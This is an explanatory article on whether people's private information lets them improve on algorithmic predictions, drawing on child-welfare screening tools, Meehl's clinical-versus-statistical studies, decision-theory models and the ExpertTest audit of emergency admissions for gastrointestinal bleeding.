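# Private human information and whether people improve on algorithms

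## What is private human information, and why might it help?

Courts, hospitals, employers and child-protection agencies use algorithms to predict how cases will turn out, but in most of these places a person still makes the final decision. Private human information is anything relevant to the outcome that this person knows but the algorithm does not receive as an input. For instance, a doctor has heard the patient talk, while the algorithm uses only lab values. One of the main arguments for letting people overrule algorithms is that even someone who predicts worse overall may know things the algorithm was never given, so combining their judgment with the algorithm's prediction could work better than using either alone.

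A child-abuse hotline provides an example. In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that uses county records to score each report from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that the child will later be placed outside the home. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed the workers who use it. In one case the tool gave a low score, but the caller had described worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The tool's inputs did not reflect the visit, and the workers sent the report for investigation despite the low score.

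The number is a risk score, a measure of how likely a bad outcome is. Screening in a report means sending it for investigation, and screening it out means closing it without one. The workers made an override, a decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation, when they screened in the report despite its low score. They had discretion, the authority to make overrides, though a supervisor who wanted to close a case scoring 18 or more had to go through a special procedure. The relative's visit was private information. The family's earlier contacts with the agency were shared information, because workers can look them up and the tool uses them too.

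Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) express the distinction in symbols in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*. A model estimates an outcome Y from features X. Other features, Z, influence Y but aren't available to the model, and machine-learning researchers call these unobservables. Private information is only the part of Z that the person knows. Much of Z is unknown to the person too, such as what happens in the home that nobody reports. Private information must also help predict Y. A screener can hear a caller's accent, which the tool can't, but this helps only if the accent predicts harm to the child.

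People often fail to use shared information, even though it is available to both them and the algorithm. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes hotline workers who struggle to make systematic use of hundreds of data elements, which the county introduced the score to condense. In *Can an Algorithm Tell When Kids Are in Danger?*, Hurley (2018) followed one call from late 2016, in which a preschool teacher reported that a three-year-old had described a man bleeding and shaking on the floor of her home. The man had apparently died of an overdose. Timothy Byrne, the screener, found old allegations against the family, none of them substantiated, and the new report fell short of the legal minimum for an investigation. The tool returned a score of 19. The county's files held the mother's drug arrests, the criminal or drug histories of three fathers and the diagnoses of two children, but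 finding all that would have taken Byrne hours, and screeners have one hour at most. Byrne was skeptical of the score, but he and his supervisor went with it. By February the mother had failed three drug tests and the county had removed the children. Shared information that nobody had time to read can therefore matter more than a vivid piece of private information.

What people hope for from discretion is complementarity, the result in which a person and an algorithm together do better than either alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the standard definition as an inequality. If L is the error over a set of cases, complementarity holds when

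L(team) < min{L(person), L(algorithm)}.

This test is demanding because a person and an algorithm together must predict better than either does alone. A doctor who predicts better after seeing a risk score, but still worse than the score by itself, does not pass. The test is also relative, so two poor predictors can pass it together and still predict poorly.

Private information is probably the most natural place to look for such a gain, but it doesn't guarantee one. If the algorithm already receives everything the person knows, the person can help only by making better use of the same facts. Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* that some experiments on human-machine teams give the person and the algorithm the same information. A disappointing result in such an experiment is weak evidence about how a team would do at a hotline.

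### Four kinds of private information

The simplest kind is a fact missing from the algorithm's inputs, though it may be recorded in a file somewhere. One Allegheny screener told Kawakami and colleagues about a high score that seemed to come mainly from including the child's father in the tool's inputs. The screener knew that the father was in jail and had no contact with the child, and the workers overrode the score. Holstein and colleagues give the example of a tool that predicts neurological recovery in comatose cardiac-arrest patients from brain-wave signals alone, while the physician also has the test results in the patient's chart.

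People also pick up information in person. A doctor sees how ill a patient looks, which is hard to record as data. In classrooms that used a real-time AI system, teachers checked its recommendations against students' body language and what the students said about their difficulties. The teachers often reinterpreted a recommendation or decided it didn't apply.

People may also know about events that happened after a model's data were recorded, which the model cannot recover however well it fits the old records. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analyzed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where caseworkers discussed 207 maltreatment reports, some with a risk score available. The model behind the score used 460 predictors from past child-welfare and public-benefits records and nothing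 from the current report. One caseworker thought a score was probably low because the family's only history was a drunk-driving charge, while the new report suggested that a divorce had led to drinking and drug problems. Others worried about a parent who had recently stopped medication or counseling.

Experience that people cannot easily put into words is the hardest kind of private information to define. The Douglas County caseworkers had a sense of what behavior is ordinary for a child of a given age, or for a parent with a newborn. They also trusted what police officers and healthcare workers told them, and doubted adults in the middle of a divorce. Rastogi and colleagues contrast this experience with a model's training data, which may cover a vast number of cases but includes only a fixed, limited set of facts about each.

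Whether experience counts as information is debatable. If two workers read the same file and only the older one notices something, we could say that the older worker has private information from earlier cases, or that both have the same information and the older one reads it better. Rastogi and colleagues list past experience among a decision-maker's inputs, separate from how the person processes them, but the line is partly a convention. For prediction, researchers need to establish whether the worker's judgment tracks the outcome after accounting for everything the algorithm used, and a worker's feeling of being experienced is not evidence that it does.

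### Three reasons for an override

A person may depart from a score without having any private information, because they weigh the shared facts differently. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post from a University of Minnesota research lab, quotes an Allegheny worker who thought a prison term from ten years ago was no longer relevant. The Allegheny score already took criminal history into account, so the worker was disputing its weight. The worker may have been right, but a model has an advantage on this kind of question because its developers can estimate from thousands of past cases how much an old conviction predicts.

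The same conviction would have been private information in Colorado, because the Douglas County model used no data on parents' criminal cases, while the caseworkers could read the court records. Eiermann and colleagues found that the caseworkers largely overlooked this difference, and some expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score.

People also override an algorithm because they are pursuing a different goal. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), a theoretical paper, assumes that a decision-maker may have information the algorithm lacks and, separately, preferences that differ from the designer's. The Allegheny tool predicts future placement, but Erin Dalton, a deputy director of the county's human services department, complained to Hurley that screeners wanted to focus on the immediate allegation, not on the child's risk a year or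 two later. A banker may approve a doubtful loan to keep a client. Rastogi and colleagues also discuss a hospital tool that used predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for patients' need for care, which led to worse provision for Black patients than for white ones. A clinician who overrides such a tool for a very sick patient with low costs may well make a better decision, even though the override makes the cost forecast less accurate.

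An observer who sees an override can't tell which of these reasons led to it, and often more than one did. Screeners in Allegheny believed that some families had high scores because separated parents kept reporting each other. The number of reports was shared information, but the feud behind them was private information that the screeners had picked up on the phone. In Douglas County, caseworkers justified four decisions to screen out by saying that the family already had a social worker or that the parents had a referral to a substance-abuse counselor. Eiermann and colleagues rightly class this as context missing from the score, but it is also a reason a new investigation would add little, even if the child's risk were as high as the score implied.

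Asking workers what they know that the tool doesn't has limited value. In Douglas County, workers looked at the score after their first discussion, and when it conflicted with their view, they mostly explained the conflict by speculating about the tool's flaws. In Allegheny, most workers knew very little about what data the tool used, and one screener asked the interviewer how it worked. The county had withheld the details to keep workers from manipulating the inputs to get the score they wanted. A worker who doesn't know what data the tool uses can believe a fact is private when the score already reflects it, and so count it twice.

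### Meehl's broken leg

The standard example of a justified override comes from *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), in which the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' judgment with simple formulas. Suppose a formula predicts, with good reason, that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the formula. The formula may be excellent, but broken legs are so rare that past data on cinema-going would contain hardly any.

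The example is convincing because a broken leg is easy to verify and its effect is close to certain. Both the facts and their effect are much less clear with a visiting relative who sounds dangerous, and with most of what strikes a professional as special about a case. The example has therefore long raised the worry that people make such exceptions too often. Overriding the formula helps only if the person is right more often than the formula in the cases where they override it.

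Meehl's own evidence gave grounds for the worry. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces several of the studies. In one, counselors at the University of Minnesota predicted the grades of 162 new students using an interview with each student, a long personal record and extra test scores. A clerk put only two numbers, high-school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. The counselors' predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.35 and 0.69 in two groups of students, and the clerk's at 0.45 and 0.70. The difference was not significant, so the extra information gave the counselors no measurable advantage. Another study, of 543 students, was closer to a test of people overriding a formula, because some counselors knew the formula's prediction before making their own. Those counselors tended to do worse than the formula, although the result was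 only borderline significant.

Across 16 to 20 such comparisons, depending on how strictly one counted, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better in all but one. Meehl cautioned that the studies gave little information about the clinicians' skill, and that nearly all the studies concerned predictions of success in school or training, reoffending, or recovery from psychosis. An interview may add little to a prediction of college grades because high-school rank is already highly informative, but a call about a child in danger may add far more to a prediction about that child.

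### How the boundary moves

Most of the field evidence on overrides concerns scores that developers built from structured records (entries in database fields). *Better Together?* (2025) reports a child-protection experiment in which the text of incoming reports never reached the state's servers, so the developers could not use it. Workers heard the full narrative read aloud before they consulted the score, and they could also look up nearly all the data behind it, so in principle almost all of the difference in information favored them.

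Structured forms can miss much of what a caseworker has written down. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compared a risk assessment adopted by more than 30 US states with the case notes of workers who used it, and found that the scores did not reflect the family risk described in the notes.

Which information is private can change. In 2018 Allegheny County added the type of allegation to its tool's inputs because workers wanted the score to reflect it. Part of what a caller said became shared information, but only as a label from a set list, and a label like "Parent/Child Conflict" can cover anything from a shouting match to something much worse. Newer models can process the notes and the recording of the call, so the caller's own words, and perhaps tone of voice, can become inputs too, but what a neighbor tells a caseworker in person stays private until somebody writes it down.

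## When does private information let a team beat the algorithm?

In principle, extra information can't make a good decision-maker worse. An ideal screener would know how often each combination of evidence leads to each outcome, and would always take the action with the best expected result. With only the algorithm's score, this screener would pick the best action for each score. If the screener also heard the caller, they could still ignore the caller's words and decide as before. The caller's words therefore improve the average result if they ever change a decision, and otherwise leave it unchanged.

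Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives the proof, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 and the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched in the 1920s. Take all the cases that share a score. Without the extra signal, the decision-maker has to choose one action for all of them. With it, they can choose separately for each value of the signal, and

average over signals of (best payoff given that signal) ≥ best payoff from a single action.

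*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) similarly finds that, under squared error, private information can only reduce the expected loss of a decision-maker who correctly interprets what the algorithm shows them.

The proof holds only if the signal costs nothing and obtaining it does not change the situation. Skyrms illustrates the second condition with a film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The decision-maker must also update their beliefs correctly and act on them. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average result, measured by the decision-maker's own goals, so a true clue can still lead to a bad decision in a particular case.

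### A thousand cases with the same score

Suppose an algorithm gives each of 1,000 cases a risk score of 30%, and 300 of them will turn out badly. A false alarm is as harmful as a missed bad case, so it makes sense to act on a case only if its risk is above 50%. Anyone who follows the score alone will clear all 1,000 cases and make 300 errors.

Now suppose a person can notice a clue that the algorithm doesn't receive. The clue is present in 200 cases, where the risk is 70%, and absent from the other 800, where the risk is 20%. That makes 140 bad cases with the clue and 160 without it, or 300 in all. The algorithm's score of 30% is therefore correct on average, but the algorithm can't tell the two groups apart.

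| Rule | False alarms | Bad cases missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the score in every case | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Override in the 200 cases with the clue | 60 | 160 | 220 |
| Override in 200 cases at random | 140 | 240 | 380 |

If the team acts on the 200 cases with the clue, it raises 60 false alarms, because 30% of those cases are harmless, and it still misses the 160 bad cases without the clue. Overriding 200 cases at random does much worse. Their average risk is only 30%, so 140 are false alarms, and the team misses 240 bad cases, which are 30% of the other 800.

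Real overrides are probably a mixture. Let q be the share of the 200 overrides that rest on the clue, with the rest falling on cases where the clue is absent. An override in a case with the clue cuts the chance of an error from 70% to 30%, which saves 0.4 errors on average. An override in a case without it raises the chance from 20% to 80%, which adds 0.6. The total is

300 − 0.4 × 200q + 0.6 × 200(1 − q) = 420 − 200q.

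The number of errors is below 300 only when q is above 60%. Random overrides hit the clue 20% of the time, which gives 380 errors in the formula, as in the table. A person with q at 50% has real information and acts on it in 100 cases, but still makes 320 errors, 20 more than the score alone. So when the score already makes the best use of the shared information, private information is necessary for a gain but not sufficient.

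The 60% threshold depends on these numbers. Overrides reduce errors whenever the average risk in the overridden cases is above 50%, so a team with a stronger clue can make more mistaken overrides and still reduce errors overall. If the risk were 90% with the clue and 15% without it, the average would still be 30%, but q would only need to exceed about 47%. Meehl's broken leg is the extreme case, where the clue makes the outcome nearly certain.

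The team can also beat the algorithm when the person is less accurate than the algorithm. Suppose a person working alone acts on all 200 cases with the clue and on another 200 that only seem worrying. This person makes 340 errors, compared with the algorithm's 300. If the same person follows the score except where the clue is present, the total falls to 220. Comparing a person's accuracy with a formula's, as Meehl's studies mostly did, therefore can't show whether the person could improve on the formula's results.

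### What the person adds to the algorithm's information

What matters is the marginal value of the person's information, meaning how much it improves decisions that already make the best use of the algorithm's output. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value v of any signal as the largest reduction in expected loss that someone could get by using it. They apply the idea to what an algorithm adds for a person. For overrides we need the reverse, where H is the person's information and A the algorithm's output:

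v(H | A) = v(H, A) − v(A).

In the example, the clue's marginal value is 80 fewer errors, the difference between 300 and 220. If the algorithm had received the clue as an input, it would have scored the two groups at 70% and 20% and made 220 errors by itself. The person's clue would still be true, but its marginal value would be zero. Marginal value falls when the algorithm's output already reflects part of what the person knows.

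Two signals can also be more useful together than separately. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an algorithm each detect 70% of true cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After one flag, the chance of disease is only 6.5%, but after two independent flags it is 83.1%. If treatment makes sense only above 50%, it takes both flags to justify it. But if the doctor is reading the same lab result as the algorithm, so that the two always agree, the second flag adds nothing and the chance stays at 6.5%.

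Researchers can estimate marginal value from the person's judgments, the algorithm's predictions and the outcomes. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this for chest X-rays in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, using blood tests as the outcome. Radiologists' written reports and each of five image-reading models contained information that the other lacked. In a second dataset, on detecting faked videos, human judgments alone captured about 15% of the available information and the algorithm's predictions about 65%. Judgments from people who saw the predictions captured only about 30%, so people may not use information even when its marginal value is large.

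Overlap has the same effect in forecasting. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can add more than a stronger but redundant one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of different language models, so asking three of them is not much better than asking one.

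How much information the person and the model share may also affect how best to combine their judgments. Rastogi and colleagues simulated a person and a model predicting an outcome from ten features, some shared and some private to each. When they shared no features, the best combination tended to blend both predictions in each case. When they shared eight, it tended more toward choosing one prediction or the other case by case, which is closer to how overrides work. The simulation picked the best weights using the test cases themselves, so it gives an upper limit on the gain rather than a forecast for real teams.

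### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect means treating overlapping evidence as independent. A doctor makes this mistake when she sees two flags from the same lab result and concludes that the chance of disease is 83%. A hotline worker makes it when he counts a fact twice, once directly and once through the algorithm's score.

Amin and colleagues' 2026 model centers on a person who wrongly treats an algorithm's estimate as independent of their own. The person and the algorithm each estimate the same unknown quantity by averaging the clues they have from a common pool. Each clue is a noisy reading of that quantity, and all clues are equally informative. The overlap λ is the share of the algorithm's clues that the person already has. The person knows how precise each average is but doesn't account for this overlap.

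Precision here is the inverse of variance. Write τ₀ for the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H for the person's evidence, τ_A for the algorithm's, and T for the sum of all three. The expected squared error of a person who double-counts is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T².

If the evidence were independent, the error would be 1/T. The rest of the error comes from the overlap. The person alone has an error of 1/(τ₀ + τ_H), and the algorithm alone has an error of 1/(τ₀ + τ_A).

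Suppose τ₀ and τ_H are both 1, the algorithm is half as precise as the person, and the person already has 85% of the algorithm's clues. Working alone, the person has an error of 0.500. An ideal user of the algorithm would reduce it to 0.496, but a person who double-counts the shared clues would increase it to 0.536.

The best arrangement depends on the overlap and on how precise the algorithm is. With τ₀ and τ_H still at 1, the model's formulas give these ranges for the algorithm's precision as a multiple of the person's:

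| Overlap | Person alone is best | Team is best | Algorithm alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | never | below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 67% | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 85% | below 1 | never | above 1 |

Below 50% overlap, even a weak algorithm helps a person who double-counts. Above 50%, a weak algorithm does harm, and the range in which the team is best narrows until it disappears, at 75% overlap with these numbers. An ideal decision-maker would never do worse than the algorithm alone, so in this model the algorithm overtakes the team only because the person double-counts. Even if a real team does worse than its algorithm, the person may still have had something to add.

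The model covers only double-counting, not other mistakes such as ignoring the algorithm entirely, which avoids double-counting but gains nothing from the algorithm. It also assumes that people know how precise the algorithm is, which seems optimistic given how little the Allegheny screeners knew about their tool. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real workplaces to future work, so the cutoffs are not estimates for a hospital or a hotline.

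### Knowing which judgment to trust

Even a person who never double-counts has to know when to prefer their own judgment. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) assume that the person and the algorithm both give calibrated probabilities, meaning that 70% of the cases they rate at 70% turn out badly. They prove that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes-or-no decision will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party. Averaging the probabilities or following the more confident party can therefore do worse than either party alone.

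Even a perfectly calibrated screener can be wrong to override the algorithm. Suppose a screener rates 400 cases at 70% risk, and 70% of them turn out badly. In 200 of them the algorithm's score is also high, and 95% turn out badly. In the other 200 the score is 30%, and 45% turn out badly. Overriding the score is a mistake in these 200 cases, because the risk is below 50%. To discover this, the screener needs to know what happened in the cases where they disagreed with the score, not just their overall record.

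The theorem makes an exception only when one party is completely certain and, being calibrated, always right; 95% confidence isn't enough. One party can then make most of the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes, as in Meehl's broken leg case. Otherwise, Peng and colleagues argue, a gain is guaranteed only if the parties' judgments are independent or the team has data on how both parties' predictions relate to outcomes. The ideal screener at the start of this section was assumed to know that relationship.

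*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) examines what a rational person can safely do with only part of this knowledge. In its main model, the person's and the AI's signals are noisy, normally distributed measurements of the truth, and the aim is to minimize squared error. The person knows how their own signal relates to the truth and how the two signals relate to each other, but not how closely the AI's signal tracks the truth. Byun and Wilder prove that the person can guarantee an improvement if the AI's signal has at least some minimum positive relationship with the truth and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's. Negatively correlated errors help because one estimate tends to be too low when the other is too high, so the errors tend to cancel.

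With positively correlated errors, a guarantee is still possible, but only if

γ < δ × Var(φ_H | θ) / Var(φ_H).

Here γ is the largest error covariance the person considers possible, δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's signal and the truth, φ_H is the person's signal and θ is the truth. So the AI must be informative enough, and the person's own signal noisy enough, to outweigh the errors they share. If the person knew exactly how good the AI was, almost any new information in its signal would be useful. Byun and Wilder extend the main result to yes-or-no decisions and to some signals that aren't normally distributed.

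Their guaranteed gain is over the person alone, so the combination may not beat the algorithm. But the mathematics is the same if we swap the person and the algorithm. That version arguably fits overrides better, because an agency can check its algorithm against thousands of old cases but may know very little about how good a screener's hunches are.

Byun and Wilder then checked whether real errors have the helpful pattern. They compared 7,383 human forecasts on 181 questions from ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, with forecasts from GPT-5, a 2025 language model. The human and model errors had a correlation of 0.963. For predictions of the results of 43 social-science survey experiments, made with the smaller GPT-5-mini, the correlation was 0.216. They also tried prompts meant to make the models err differently from people, but the correlation was negative in only one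 of 12 combinations of prompt and dataset.

In that one case, the prompt told the model to go against typical forecasters on the survey experiments. The model's squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, more than three times that of the human forecasts. But combining its predictions with the human ones reduced the error to 0.00490, from 0.00524 for recalibrated human forecasts alone. This was a larger reduction than the model's more accurate predictions had given, although the differences are small.

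These datasets are weak evidence about hotlines or hospitals, because forecasters and language models work largely from the same public information, whereas a hotline screener has listened to the caller. Some of the correlation on ForecastBench is probably unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who gave it a low chance is wrong in the same direction.

### Better reasoning and better recording

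A more capable algorithm doesn't necessarily remove the person's advantage. In the 1,000 cases, no algorithm can separate the 200 from the 800 if all its inputs are unrelated to the clue. If some inputs are related to it, a better algorithm can partly infer the clue, so the person adds less.

Amin and colleagues' model shows a limit on how far a better algorithm can reduce a person's private information. Suppose the world contains 100 clues, of which 60 are in a form the algorithm can use. The person has 20 clues, including 10 of those 60. An algorithm that uses a random 30 of its 60 will share about five with the person, and one that uses all 60 will share ten. The overlap, which Amin and colleagues define as the fraction of the algorithm's clues that the person also has, stays at about one-sixth because the algorithm picks up new and redundant clues at the same rate. The number of clues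 that only the person has falls from about 15 to 10, and better reasoning can't reduce it further because those 10 aren't in a form the algorithm can use.

Better recording can give the algorithm clues that previously only people could use. *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which an algorithm looks at the same facts about everyone, while a human evaluator chooses which facts to look at for each individual. In the model, giving the algorithm more facts generally outweighs the benefit of that choice, unless the individual under evaluation knows precisely how the facts relate to one another. People can also reduce the overlap between what they know and what the algorithm knows. If they know what the algorithm already receives, they can spend their time finding out other things.

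## How can researchers tell an informed override from a mistaken one?

The outcome of one case reveals little about whether an override was informed, because outcomes depend partly on chance. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the choice more likely to be right can still turn out wrong. A random override can also happen to be right. Researchers therefore need many cases, and the obvious approach is to compare the accuracy of people's judgments with the algorithm's.

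Accuracy can be misleading, though. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, imagine an outcome that depends on two things:

Y = X + U + noise.

The algorithm receives only X, and its best prediction is X itself. The expert sees both X and U but uses only their signs. The expert's prediction is the sum of +1 or −1 for X, +1 or −1 for U, and some random error. In simulations with X spread evenly between −2 and 2 and U between −1 and 1, the algorithm had a mean squared error of 1.33 and the expert 2.67. Even after Alur and colleagues rescaled the expert's predictions to fit the outcomes as closely as possible, the error was 1.92.

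Yet the expert's predictions contain information about U that no algorithm could extract from X. Someone who knows X can subtract the expert's reaction to it, and the remainder is a noisy indication of whether U is positive. Adding a quarter of that remainder to the algorithm's prediction would reduce the error from 1.33 to about 1.21.

Suppose another expert ignores U and reacts only to the sign of X, with the same random error. With these numbers, this expert's mean squared error is also 2.67, but their predictions add nothing to the algorithm's. The two experts are equally accurate, but only the first has useful private information. They differ in whether the part of their judgment that X doesn't explain tracks the outcome (signal) or doesn't (noise). As an example of noise, Alur and colleagues cite a study that found judges gave longer juvenile sentences after a local university football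 team unexpectedly lost.

### Missing outcomes, thresholds and other goals

Researchers often can't observe the outcomes they need because those outcomes are seen only for cases decided one way. This is called the selective labels problem. A court finds out whether a defendant commits a crime while awaiting trial only if the judge releases them, and an employer finds out how well an applicant works only after hiring them.

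In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes advising a company that made small loans, as a graduate student, and finding that only some of the loan officers' overrides could be checked. If an officer approved a loan that the algorithm would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. If an officer refused a loan that the algorithm would have approved, no loan was made, so there was no repayment record to check.

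Private information makes the problem worse. If officers used only the recorded facts, researchers could estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid from the outcomes of approved applicants with the same records. But an officer may have refused someone because of something in the interview, so the refused applicants may be riskier than their records suggest. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that researchers may then be able to estimate only a range for an algorithm's performance, unless they make further assumptions about the missing outcomes. If every officer refuses a certain kind of applicant, there are no approved applicants of that kind to compare them with, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that an algorithm can't learn anything about the group without further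 assumptions. Disagreement between officers can help, because one may approve the kind of applicant that another refuses. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) considers loan, bail and hiring decisions made by several people, all of whom may use facts missing from the data.

The missing outcomes matter most for an algorithm-only benchmark, an estimate of what would have happened if people had always followed the algorithm's ranking. Suppose officers refused 100 applicants whom the algorithm would have approved. If all 100 would have defaulted, the algorithm would have made 100 more errors than the officers on these applicants. If all would have repaid, it would have made 100 fewer. Without further assumptions, the difference between the two error counts could fall anywhere in this 200-error range.

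A randomized trial can answer the narrower question of exactly how much an algorithm's advice changes the number of errors loan officers make. D'Amour explains a result by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, which shows that this can be measured by giving officers the advice for only some decisions, even though nobody observes whether refused applicants would have repaid. Randomization gives both groups about the same number of good applicants, so if one group approves 30 more of them, the other must have refused 30 more. The result assumes that an applicant's repayment depends on getting the loan and not on how the officer reached the decision. The trial gives only a range for how the number of errors would change if the algorithm decided alone.

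Researchers also find it hard to separate better prediction from a different threshold. Suppose two groups of loan officers each review 1,000 applicants. The officers without advice approve 600, of whom 40 default, and the officers with advice approve 650, of whom 60 default. The default rate is higher with advice, at 9.2% rather than 6.7%, but the officers with advice also approve 30 more people who repay, so they make ten fewer errors in total. If a default is five times as bad as a wrongful refusal, however, their decisions are worse overall. These figures don't show whether advice made the officers better at telling applicants apart, because it also made them more lenient. Studies of bail try to avoid this problem by comparing judges and algorithms at the same release rate.

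People may also have goals that the measured outcome doesn't fully reflect. Researchers call the resulting error omitted payoffs bias, a term used in *Ground(less) Truth* (2023). When the Douglas County caseworkers closed a report because the family already had a social worker, a later removal of the child would have counted as a missed case, even if the caseworkers had judged the risk correctly.

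### How ExpertTest works

Alur and colleagues' 2023 method, ExpertTest, asks only whether people's judgments contain information about the outcome beyond the recorded inputs. Write Ŷ for the person's judgment. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X.

The null hypothesis is that the judgment and the outcome are independent among cases with the same recorded inputs. If a doctor admits one of two patients with identical records and sends the other home, the hypothesis implies that the choice was unrelated to which patient was in more danger, so swapping the two decisions would do no harm on average.

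To run the test, researchers pair cases whose inputs are as similar as possible and count the person's errors in those pairs. They then toss a coin for each pair and, on heads, swap the two judgments while leaving the outcomes in place. They count the errors again, and repeat the swapping and counting many times. The p-value is the share of these reshuffled datasets with fewer errors than the real one, with ties decided by a coin toss. A small p-value means that luck alone would rarely produce a record as good as the person's.

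This invented example has five pairs of patients. The two patients in each pair have identical recorded inputs, and a bad outcome means that the patient needed to be in the hospital.

| Pair | First patient | Second patient | Actual errors | Errors after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Admitted, bad outcome | Sent home, fine | 0 | 2 |
| B | Admitted, bad outcome | Sent home, fine | 0 | 2 |
| C | Admitted, bad outcome | Sent home, fine | 0 | 2 |
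| D | Admitted, fine | Sent home, bad outcome | 2 | 0 |
| E | Admitted, bad outcome | Admitted, fine | 1 | 1 |

The doctor made three errors. Pair E can't affect the result, because the doctor treated both patients the same way. Tossing a coin to decide whether to swap each of the other four pairs has 16 equally likely results. Only one, swapping D alone, gives fewer than three errors. Four give exactly three: swapping nothing, or swapping D and one of A, B or C. Counting each tie as half, the p-value is (1 + 4/2)/16, or about 19%, so luck could easily explain this doctor's record. With ten times as many pairs in the same proportions, the p-value would be below 0.1%.

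A swap never changes how many patients the doctor admits, so a doctor can't pass the test just by being stricter. A swap that adds errors adds one unnecessary admission and one missed patient, so the result also doesn't depend on which error is worse.

The pairs have to match closely. If two patients differ in their recorded inputs, the doctor may be reacting to a difference that an algorithm could use too. Alur and colleagues simulated 500 cases with three continuous inputs and an expert who had no private information. When the test had to pair every case, even with a poor match, it wrongly found private information every time. The test worked much better with closer matches. In the example with X and U, using 100 pairs from 1,000 cases, it detected the expert's private information in 94% of simulations at the 5% threshold. When they added U to the recorded inputs, it found such information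 in only 3%.

### Emergency admissions for gastrointestinal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied ExpertTest to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three US hospitals with gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a simple points score from 0 to 23 based on nine facts: sex, pulse, blood pressure, two blood tests, and whether the patient has heart failure, has liver disease, has black stools or has fainted with the bleeding. Under guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 are considered safe to send home.

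A bad outcome meant that the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and returned within 30 days. About 42% of patients had a bad outcome. The table compares the doctors' decisions with rules that admit everyone above a certain score.

| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with bad outcomes admitted | Other patients sent home |
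|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Accuracy depends heavily on the threshold. Admitting only patients with scores above 7 gives the largest number of correct decisions, but it sends home more than a quarter of the patients who later have a bad outcome. Doctors presumably accept many unnecessary admissions to avoid that. They did slightly better than the rule of admitting anyone with a score above 0, which catches about the same share of bad outcomes as they did.

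ExpertTest gave strong evidence that the doctors used information beyond the nine inputs. Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients who matched exactly on all nine. Swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in two, giving a p-value below 0.001. With only 100 pairs, swapping would have added errors in five and removed errors in one. For that split, the hand calculation gives (1 + 6/2)/64, or about 6%, and the reported p-value was 0.061.

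Selective labels are less of a problem here than in lending. Emergency doctors decided whom to admit, but a specialist usually decided which admitted patients needed a procedure, and the hospitals recorded which discharged patients came back. Some of the problem probably remains, because only admitted patients could have a procedure recorded, and a discharged patient might have returned to a hospital outside the system. Admission could therefore be linked to recorded bad outcomes even if the doctors had no private information.

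### What a rejection does not show

A rejection shows only that the judgments contain information beyond X, and in this study X is crude. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score reduces pulse to two categories and blood pressure to three, so a doctor who reads the exact numbers has more information than the score's inputs provide. A better algorithm could use those numbers too. Alur and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the exact values of pulse, blood pressure and the two blood tests. With 1,000 pairs, swaps would have added errors in 36 and removed them in six, and the p-value was again below 0.001. No two patients matched exactly this time, but the pairs were very close.

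The rounding therefore probably doesn't explain the result. But the doctors may have used facts in the patient's chart that the score leaves out, such as whether the patient was taking blood thinners. The evidence that doctors knew something beyond the nine inputs is strong, but the test doesn't show that they knew more than a modern model could learn from the full medical record.

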